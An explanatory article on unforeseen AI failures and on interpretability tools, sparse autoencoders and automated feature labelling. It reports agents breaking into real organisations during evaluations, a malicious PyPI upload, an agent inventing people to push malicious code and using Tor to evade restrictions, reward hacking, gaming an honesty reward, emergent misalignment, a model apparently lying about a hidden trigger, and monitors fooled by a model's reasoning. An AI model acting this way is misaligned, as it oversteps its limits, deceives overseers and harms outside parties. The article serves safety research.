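# Unknown unknowns in superhuman AI models and whether automated interpretability can anticipate them

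## What an unknown unknown is and why capable models make it harder to foresee

In AI safety, an unknown unknown is a failure of an AI model that nobody responsible for the model has thought of, so no test for it exists. These models are mostly language models, which generate text and increasingly use this ability to carry out tasks on computers. Developers test them before release with evaluations, which are sets of questions and tasks for which somebody has decided beforehand what a bad response looks like. Evaluations exist for flattery, cheating on programming tasks and helping with biological weapons because people had already thought of those failures. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in *A “diff” tool for AI* that human-written benchmarks can test only for risks that people have already thought of and learned to measure.

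Interpretability researchers study the computation inside a model as well as its answers. A large model contains far more than people could examine, so researchers increasingly use automated interpretability, which uses other AI models to explain what the model's internal parts or states represent and to test those explanations. Some researchers hope it will expose failures that nobody has anticipated.

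Few companies had committed to any such search by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18% overall. Most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their policies covered only fixed categories such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The scores measure written commitments, and the companies' practice may have been better or worse.

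### Unknown to whom

Engineers already spoke of unknown unknowns in the 1950s, but the phrase became famous in 2002, when US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld used it at a news briefing. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) drew on his remark to define the term in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*. A known unknown is a gap in a person's knowledge that they know about and have in mind at the time, while an unknown unknown is a gap they do not know about. The same fact can therefore be a known unknown for one person and an unknown unknown for another.

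Their main example is roulette. A European wheel has the numbers 1 to 36 and a 0; an American wheel also has a 00. A gambler who has only ever heard of European roulette sits down at an American table and does not consider the 00, because he doesn't know it exists. A second gambler knows both wheels but mistakes this one for European and rules the 00 out. Either would be surprised if it came up, for different reasons. As Faulkner and colleagues strictly define the terms, the next spin is still a known unknown, since both gamblers know that they cannot tell the result. But the first gambler is unaware of one of the possible outcomes. Writers on AI usually use "unknown unknown" to mean this kind of missing outcome, since a developer knows that a new model may fail somehow but may not have thought of the particular failure.

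An unknown unknown differs from a known risk of unknown size. A developer who wonders whether a model could help somebody make a nerve agent may have no idea how likely that is, but can name the event and commission a test for it. Economists distinguish risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Both usually assume that somebody has listed the outcomes. The first gambler gives each of 37 pockets a probability of 1/37. These add up to one even though the wheel has a 38th pocket, so checking the sum would not reveal the omission.

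*Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) distinguishes unknown unknowns from "unknown knowns", which others know about but the person assessing the risk does not, and from events the assessor has considered but dismissed as too improbable. The distinction between unknown unknowns and unknown knowns is less useful for AI models. If an outside researcher has described a failure in a paper that nobody at the company has read, the company still has no test for it, though it could easily fix this by reading the paper.

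Smithson points out in *How can we know unknown unknowns?* that people can name someone else's unknown unknowns, or their own past ones, but never their own present ones, because once they can name something, it is no longer an unknown unknown. Smithson advises spending time with people who know different things. An AI interpreter might help in the same way, although one that learned from much the same writing as its developers may share their blind spots.

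### An older sense in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers first used the phrase more narrowly, for cases where a model is highly confident and wrong. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a firm that classifies web pages so that advertisers can avoid those with hate speech. Suppose that one page in a thousand contains hate speech and that the classifier errs on 5% of pages of each type. Among 20,000 pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. A person checking pages at random would have to read all 20,000 to find it. Checking the pages on which the classifier is unsure is faster, but it steers the checker away from the confident mistakes.

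Attenberg and colleagues instead paid members of the public to find pages that would fool the classifier, with a bonus of up to 50 cents that rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% in the usual sampled check. In a quarter of the errors, the classifier had rated an offensive page harmless with complete confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, automated part of this search. Their example is an image classifier that confidently mislabels white dogs. The algorithm chooses which region of the data a person should check next, balancing regions that have already yielded errors against unexplored ones.

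In this older work, the firm always knew what counted as a mistake, such as a wrong label for whether a page contained hate speech, and only had to find where the mistakes were. A language model may make a type of mistake that isn't on the developer's list.

### Three degrees

Unforeseen failures can be more or less foreign to the people they surprise, and it helps to distinguish three degrees.

The first degree is a new instance of a known kind of failure. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, while working on a coding benchmark. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this was outside the intended scope and that its peers were doing it too. The attack on a real company was new, but researchers had long known that agents reach goals in ways their users did not intend, which they call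 reward hacking. Fortune (2025) was reporting on it more than a year before the attack.

The second degree is a known kind of failure with an unexpected cause. Testers already look for malicious advice, but few would have looked for it in a model fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) only on insecure computer code. Such fine-tuning can nevertheless produce broadly harmful behaviour, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

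The third degree is a behaviour for which nobody yet has a concept. No well-documented failure of a language model clearly belongs here, partly because documenting a failure requires describing it. Anthropic uses an analogy for a flaw in one method of comparing models that also applies here. The French word *dépaysement* means the particular feeling of being in a foreign country. A dictionary that has to match every French word with an English one will translate it as "disorientation", and readers will not notice that anything is missing. An AI interpreter that has to describe every internal state in existing words could make the same mistake.

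The borders between the degrees depend on how broadly one defines a "kind" of failure. If "the model does harm" counts as one kind, every failure is a new instance of something known. The degrees still matter because they call for different remedies. Testers can catch more first-degree failures by running familiar tests in more varied settings, and more second-degree failures by repeating all their tests after every change in training, including changes that look harmless. Neither remedy helps with third-degree failures, because nobody could write the test or say what counts as failing it.

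### Three moments of discovery

A developer can discover a failure before training, by examining the training data and the plan for using it; after training but before release, by examining the finished model; or after harm has occurred. Anticipating a failure means finding it at one of the first two stages. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI learned of the problem after release and withdrew the update within days. Harm can also occur before release, as in the Hugging Face incident, which happened while the agents were taking a test.

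The GPT-4o case is a good argument for waiting until problems appear and then fixing them, because the damage was limited and the developer could undo the change. Aviation became safe largely because people studied accidents. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why AI developers may not be able to rely on the same method. Some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, would be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to apply the lesson. Abilities can improve faster than safeguards, and a model might hide what it can do during tests. Competition between companies also rewards speed.

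### What is inside a model

Developers choose a structure containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training program changes these little by little until the model predicts text well, so developers do not write the model's behaviour line by line. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told VandeHei and Allen that developers are "sort of growing it". Fine-tuning continues this process with fewer, more specialised examples, such as helpful conversations, so it changes weights that already encode a great deal.

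When a user types a sentence, the model splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It encodes the model's internal state at that point and often contains thousands of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

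Single entries in an activation seldom mean anything that a person could name. Certain combinations do. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one describable thing, such as a language or a tone of flattery. If **h** is an activation and **v** is the direction of a feature, both of them lists of *d* numbers, the strength of the feature at that point is

*v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *v*<sub>d</sub>*h*<sub>d</sub>.

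Researchers can also add a multiple of **v** to **h** while the model is running and see how its output changes, which is called steering. In one of OpenAI's open models, Anthropic's researchers found a feature connected with refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they turned it up, the model cited copyright in refusing to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Steering provides good evidence that a feature influences behaviour and does not merely accompany it.

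A developer who tests a model by asking it questions learns only about what those questions cover. Asking the model about itself does not solve this problem. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour and concluded that models have "a theory of AI behavior, not a self-model", meaning that the descriptions fit AI systems in general better than the particular model that gave them. The reasoning that many models write out before answering is more informative, but as Fortune noted, it may not match the steps the model actually takes. Activations exist for every input, whether or not anyone has thought of a question, and an AI interpreter can examine more of them than any human team could.

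Tools for reading a model's activations may add little to what a careful reader could learn from the text. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how a model's behaviour would change if someone edited its prompt. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript. The experiment tested explanations of behaviour that was already known, which is easier than discovering it.

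### Thinking of it, bringing it out, judging it

The search for unlisted behaviours has three stages. Ideation is coming up with a hypothesis about what a model might do. Elicitation is getting the model to do it reliably without introducing the behaviour. Evaluation is measuring how often it happens.

Emergent misalignment shows that a behavior can be much harder to suspect than to elicit. Once someone suspects that training on insecure code has made a model malicious in general, eliciting the behavior takes little more than asking the model ordinary open-ended questions many times, and a second model can grade the answers. Researchers have since found traces of the effect in models' internals, but only after it was public and they knew what to look for, so it is still unclear whether the same methods would have led anyone to it beforehand.

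Elicitation is sometimes the harder stage, because a model may misbehave only once in a million conversations or only after a secret phrase. But a team working on elicitation has a target, so it can try thousands of prompts, begin the model's answer for it, or steer its activations, and see which attempts come closer. A team working on ideation has no target to compare its attempts with. The participants in *Beat the Machine* did well partly because the firm had done the ideation for them by having them look for hate speech that the classifier had passed as harmless. Developers can draw hypotheses from their own intuition, lists that an AI model proposes, searches of the training data, or features inside the model. Only the last two don't start from what people, or models trained on their writing, already think might go wrong.

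### Superhuman ability

A superhuman model is one that exceeds the best human experts in a given domain, though not necessarily in every domain. In mathematics, such a model is no longer hypothetical. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof by working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

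The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as correct within a day. People can hardly read the proof, however. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it is 60,000 pages long, though Alpöge has said that most of it is probably unnecessary. Mathematicians could trust a proof they did not understand because Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, already contained the exact statement, and several independent programs could check the proof against it. The Riemann hypothesis was a pure known unknown, whereas nobody has written down a statement against which to check a model's behaviour.

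More ability also gives a model more ways to fail. A model that cannot find security holes will not break into a company to pass a benchmark, however badly its training has gone. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of five steps has 100,000 possible courses of action. With twenty actions and ten steps, it has about ten trillion. These counts exaggerate the problem, since most courses of action are harmless or amount to the same thing, but testers still add to their lists of possible failures one idea at a time, and they draw those ideas largely from what people would do. More capable models do not necessarily fail more often, because they can help write the lists and they follow instructions more reliably in many respects.

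The UK AI Security Institute ran into this difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the model set up fake accounts to get free computing power and contacted simulated people for help, both without authorisation. Both actions occurred in scenarios that the institute's researchers had designed by hand to look for a broader set of behaviours. The evaluation used a limited number of scenarios and targeted one very specific type of misconduct, and the researchers think it very unlikely that they have found every relevant form of undesirable behaviour.

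## What waiting and watching has found

Developers can watch their models during research, testing and everyday use and fix failures as they appear, rather than try to anticipate them. This approach avoids searching for failures that may not exist, and it has led to some of the most surprising discoveries about language models. How much harm it allows depends largely on who notices a failure and how soon.

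### How researchers found emergent misalignment

Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley led by Owain Evans, came across emergent misalignment while studying how well language models can describe their own behaviour. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the team fine-tuned models on examples of people taking gambles, such as choosing a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The examples did not contain words like "risk", but a fine-tuned model described its way of making decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking".

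The team wanted another example, and Evans suggested insecure code. They adapted an existing dataset into 6,000 exchanges in which a user, apparently a novice, asks for something simple, such as a function that copies a file. The assistant replies with code that contains a security hole, without warning the user. The team told *Nature*'s referees that they had removed all comments and checked the variable names so that nothing in the data explicitly mentioned security (*Peer Review File*).

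The fine-tuned model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100. The researchers then asked it to rate its alignment, meaning how well its goals and values match what people want, and it gave itself 40. Jan Betley, who worked on the model, mentioned this to his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology. She suggested asking it for a napalm recipe. The model refused, but Betley went on to ask it harmless questions, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner. Some of the answers listed leading Nazis, and others said that AI should enslave humans. "It was like a totally accidental finding," Betley told Quanta. Evans also told the podcast AXRP (2025) that no theory had led the team to look for the effect.

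The clue was the model's description of itself, and *Strangers to Themselves* gives good reason to distrust that kind of evidence. The same series of experiments showed how it can mislead. The team trained another version of the model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Other models with hidden triggers were somewhat more likely than usual to say they had one, but this model was less likely than usual to say so. Evans thinks it was probably lying, since it had become more deceptive in general.

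He was sceptical of the discovery at first, because heavy fine-tuning on one task can break a model, and a broken model might give alarming answers at random. To check, the team trained several comparison models. One learned from almost the same requests with secure code in the replies. At most 1 or 2% of its answers were misaligned, so practice at coding could not explain the result. Another learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for the security holes, say for a computer security class. This model behaved almost normally. Evans takes this to mean that the misaligned model had learned from the assistant's apparent malice towards the user. One of Nature's referees thought it just as likely that the innocent setting had led the comparison model back to its usual answers.

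The team also compared the model with a "jailbroken" one, which they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. Evans (2025) described the two as very different in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk that April. The model trained on insecure code mostly refused harmful requests, as it had with the napalm recipe, but gave malicious answers to innocent ones. A standard test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests would therefore have missed most of the problem.

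The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight open-ended questions that brought out the effect well, and 5.9% of the time on a larger set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers in thousands of attempts. At the 5.9% rate, a tester who asked ten questions once each would have had a slightly better than even chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

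More capable models generally showed a stronger effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer misaligned answers than GPT-4o, and a later study found that the newer GPT-4.1 gave them 48% of the time after training on insecure code. Evans suggested on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a model can learn malice from this code only if it recognises the security hole and understands that the user did not ask for it. If he is right, a developer who tests a dataset on a small model may get a clean result that does not hold for a large one.

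### A result that experts did not predict

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers, who had not seen the results, to predict the outcome of the experiment. They did not expect what the team had found. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a pre-registered survey of experts, meaning that the team recorded its plan beforehand, and treats the result as a sign of how poorly researchers understand what models learn from examples. The survey, which Evans called a "little survey", shows that the effect was not obvious to people who work in the field, though it cannot show that nobody could have foreseen it.

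The survey is valuable because people who know a result tend to overestimate how easily they would have predicted it. Nature's referees, who knew the result, disagreed about how surprising it was. One called the jump from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising". Another was not surprised, because earlier research had found that a single direction in models' activations governs refusal, so training on a narrow dataset might switch refusal off everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal concerns harmful requests, whereas their model gave harmful answers to harmless ones. Results from the jailbroken comparison model support this distinction. Even if the second referee's explanation were correct, nobody seems to have used it to predict the effect.

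Later research has questioned how solid the effect is. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports results from models fine-tuned on harmless datasets of aesthetic and scatological preferences. The usual scoring method, in which another AI model grades the answers, classed 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned. Some malicious datasets produce rates no higher. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but traced most of the apparent cure to a difference in answer length. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate depends on the grader, the threshold and the questions, and a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour.

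A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that malice in the training data caused the misbehaviour. The contrast between secure and insecure code in GPT-4o, and the much higher rate in GPT-4.1, are stronger evidence. The critics' results also make misbehaviour harder to discover, because if harmless data can cause it, developers cannot tell which training runs need extra tests by looking for malicious data.

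The effect has also occurred outside experiments designed to produce it. AI companies train some models to answer every request, however harmful, so that staff can measure the models' dangerous capabilities. Evans told 80,000 Hours that models of this type at Anthropic had some malicious tendencies of their own, which the company had not intended. Anthropic did not release these models, but its researchers were using them to develop other models.

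### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less serious failure, in which several generations of the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began looking into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to add those words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but no evaluation had flagged the change.

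The numbers did not look alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase some months later. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in its responses as in the rest. OpenAI suspected that the cause was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, compared answers containing the creature words with answers to the same tasks without them. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with creature words.

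The habit also spread to conversations in which nobody had selected the Nerdy personality. OpenAI attributes this to reusing some of the model's own answers as training examples, which made the model even more likely to produce the words. A wider search found the same habit with "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and employees noticed its goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex. The company had to add an instruction to avoid them. Mother Jones (2026) notes that OpenAI published its explanation the day after a report in Wired. Users, employees and one researcher's hunch were enough to find the problem, and it harmed hardly anyone. But OpenAI took about four months after the first clear sign to withdraw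 the personality, long enough for the fault to reach another model.

### Break-ins during safety tests

After OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the results. Staff started on July 23 with 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, they had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

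All three incidents happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that had built the exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one and got into a database. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

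The earliest of these attacks dated from April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic knew of them. The two victims that the company reached had not noticed them either. The attacks occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the fact. Such a sample can easily include none of the six runs.

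In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that the special search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incident as serious.

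Anthropic regards the attacks as more severe forms of two failings it already knew about: recklessness in pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning about whether a situation is real. Its tests before release still did not anticipate them. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's own limits.

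Finding the incidents did not immediately explain them. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic also tested new AI monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation.

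The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own incident much faster. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August, security staff noticed on the morning of July 28 that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour. It then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them, the earliest from July 25. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused.

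AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as the models improved. The institute's general security monitoring, which was not designed for these tests, raised the alarm. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosts the project. If it had found another way around them, AISI might have taken longer to notice.

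Watching can also catch a problem before a model is finished. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

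### Reading users' reactions

These discoveries relied heavily on somebody happening to notice something odd. OpenAI has tried to make watching more systematic by having AI models read conversations with ChatGPT. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) starts from the idea that people react when a model fails them, even if they do not realise it has failed.

First, AI judges, which are reasoning models that OpenAI uses internally, search past conversations for cases where the user's mood gets worse. They use only conversations from users whose settings allow it. For each case, a judge then considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused the change, and supports its diagnosis with quotations. Finally, AI models group the diagnoses to show which problems recur. The judges don't need a list of failures to look for.

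In one conversation, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where it was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, using out-of-date sources, and stood by its answer when the user questioned it. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows when the user may have meant only certain cells, and the user lost all their data. Nobody could tell that ChatGPT had misread the request until the user ran the macro and complained. ChatGPT also ended eight messages in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it. Each offer was harmless, but the user became annoyed enough by the repetition to ask it to stop.

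Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Mood is therefore a useful but weak clue. Suppose mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, the judges would examine only the 10,000 in which mood worsened, so they could find at most 200 violations and would miss the 900 in the other 90,000.

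As a check, Sheahan used the method to compare GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. It reproduced known differences, such as that GPT-5 has a cooler tone and makes fewer false statements. This is good evidence that the judges respond to real features of the models, but not that they can find something new. The seven examples that Sheahan describes in detail are also of familiar kinds, such as overconfidence, broken promises and helping with a possible scam.

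Newer judges did better than older ones. Sheahan tested them on a mixture of real conversations and ones in which people had deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. The judges rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7, and GPT-5's ratings agreed with those of human experts more closely than those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, which in turn did better than the still older o1. The F1 scores followed the same order. If *P* is the share of a judge's alarms that are correct and *R* is the share of real problems it finds, then

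F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A judge can get a high score only if both shares are high. The newer judges scored higher mainly because they found more of the real problems. Sheahan concludes that this kind of oversight will improve as models do. But problems were more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in normal use. And because human experts supplied the correct ratings, the scores cannot measure whether a judge would recognise a problem the experts had missed.

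The method also needs a user who reacts. People who enjoyed the sycophantic GPT-4o's flattery would probably have shown no drop in mood, and someone who receives a subtly wrong medical answer may leave satisfied. An agent that works alone for hours has no user whose mood could be checked. Both the Anthropic and the AISI incidents involved such agents, and the people they harmed or tried to deceive were not in any conversation that OpenAI's judges could have read. The judges can also find a problem by luck, as they did with a possible scam involving a request for a gift card. They flagged it because they took the distress in messages the user was writing to someone else as a sign of the user's own mood.

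Even when everything works, the judges find damage only after it has happened, because they read old conversations. The user with the spreadsheet had lost the data before there was anything for them to find.

### When waiting is reasonable

Researchers have good reasons to rely on observation. Sheahan argues that some unknown unknowns will inevitably appear only in real use, because no laboratory can reproduce its full range. Researchers also know that an observed failure is real, whereas they may pursue a predicted one that would never have happened. The experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, which suggests that unaided human foresight is a poor substitute for observation.

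Each discovery can also protect later models. After its incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked PyPI. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The company is unsure how well the simulation reflects real behaviour, but it can now test for a failure it had not thought to test for before.

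The cost of waiting can be put roughly into a formula. Suppose that a failure occurs *r* times a day and does an average amount of harm *h* each time. If it goes unnoticed for *D* days and takes another *F* days to fix, the total harm is about

*r* × *h* × (*D* + *F*).

With the goblins, *r* was large and the delay lasted months, but *h* was close to zero, so OpenAI lost little by waiting. With the sycophantic GPT-4o, *h* was larger, but *D* and *F* added up to only days. Waiting is reasonable for failures like these, which are small, easy to see and reversible. A company can make waiting reasonable for more failures by releasing models gradually, keeping old versions ready and watching more closely, each of which reduces *r*, *D* or *F*.

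The break-ins don't fit this description well. They were rare, but a single one could expose a company's data, and one went unnoticed for seven months. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that block suspicious actions as they happen, and it reports that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. But it designed them after learning what to look for, so they might not catch a different kind of failure.

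The formula fails for irreversible harms such as an engineered pandemic, because it assumes there will be a chance to fix the problem. Statistics on past use provide limited reassurance here, since even a long record without an accident can only put an upper limit on how often accidents occur.

Waiting also becomes riskier because more capable agents can do more before anybody intervenes and may be better at persuading the people and monitors meant to stop them. AISI found no real-world harm from its incident, but in several cases the outcome depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". If the maintainer had been less suspicious, the agent's malicious code could have entered software that other people use.

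## Listing a model's internal features and labelling them automatically

A list of everything a model can represent might help developers anticipate failures that have not yet happened, which they cannot do just by watching the model. Researchers build such lists mainly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Because the list often has tens of thousands of features, researchers use another AI model to label them.

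### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes, would be the simplest units to list, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image models that respond to both poetry and dice.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. The model can give each feature its own direction with tolerable interference, because any one text involves only a few features. Some neurons must then help represent several features.

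Suppose a layer has two neurons but the model has to represent three features, for French, law and recipes. It could use the directions (1, 0) for French, (−0.6, 0.8) for law and (−0.6, −0.8) for recipes. An English legal text in which the law feature has strength 2 would then produce the activation (−1.2, 1.6). Each direction stands for a single subject, but neither neuron does, since the first is negative for both law and recipes, and the second is positive for law and negative for recipes.

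### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has to recover these directions without knowing them beforehand. Its encoder turns an activation **h**, with *d* numbers, into a longer list **z** with one strength for each of *m* features. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

**z** = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>**h** + **b**<sub>enc</sub>)

**ĥ** = *W*<sub>dec</sub>**z** + **b**<sub>dec</sub>

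Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants **b**. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature, so the decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

*L* = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*<sub>m</sub>|)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the SAE for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild each activation from thousands of features, which would be no easier to understand than the original numbers. A common alternative, the top-K SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest strengths, setting the rest to zero.

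In the example with two neurons, suppose the decoder already has the right three directions and the encoder measures the strength of each by the usual sum of products, *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂. For the English legal text, this gives −1.2 for French, 2 for law and −0.56 for recipes. ReLU leaves only the 2, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.2.

A French legal text with strength 1 for French and 2 for law has the activation (−0.2, 1.6). The same encoder gives −0.2, 1.4 and −1.16, so only the law feature is active, and the decoder returns (−0.84, 1.12). The squared error is 0.64 and the loss is 0.78. The SAE has missed the French entirely, yet its reconstruction accounts for about 75% of the activation's squared length. Other encoder weights would give the correct strengths and reduce the loss to 0.3. Training pushes the SAE towards those weights, but if French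 legal texts are very rare in the training data, the mistake adds almost nothing to the average loss and may never be corrected.

Real SAEs are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some with 73,728 features on a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. Some of the features SAEs learn are very specific, even though nobody chooses them in advance. Examples in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) include one for the dangers of bleach and ammonia and one for the Byzantine Empire that responds to English, French and Spanish texts.

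### Naming the features

An SAE numbers its features but doesn't label them. The usual method for labelling them comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to neurons. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron, then described what the neuron responded to. It then predicted, from the description alone, how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a text. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the description scored.

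OpenAI labelled all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, which was already an old model. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident descriptions. One reason was that a short description cannot fit a neuron that responds to unrelated things. Researchers therefore moved on to SAE features and often used simpler tests.

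In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, a model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a label for it. A second model uses the label to predict which of 100 texts activate the feature, when half of them do. The score is the share of texts it classifies correctly, so random guessing would give about 0.5.

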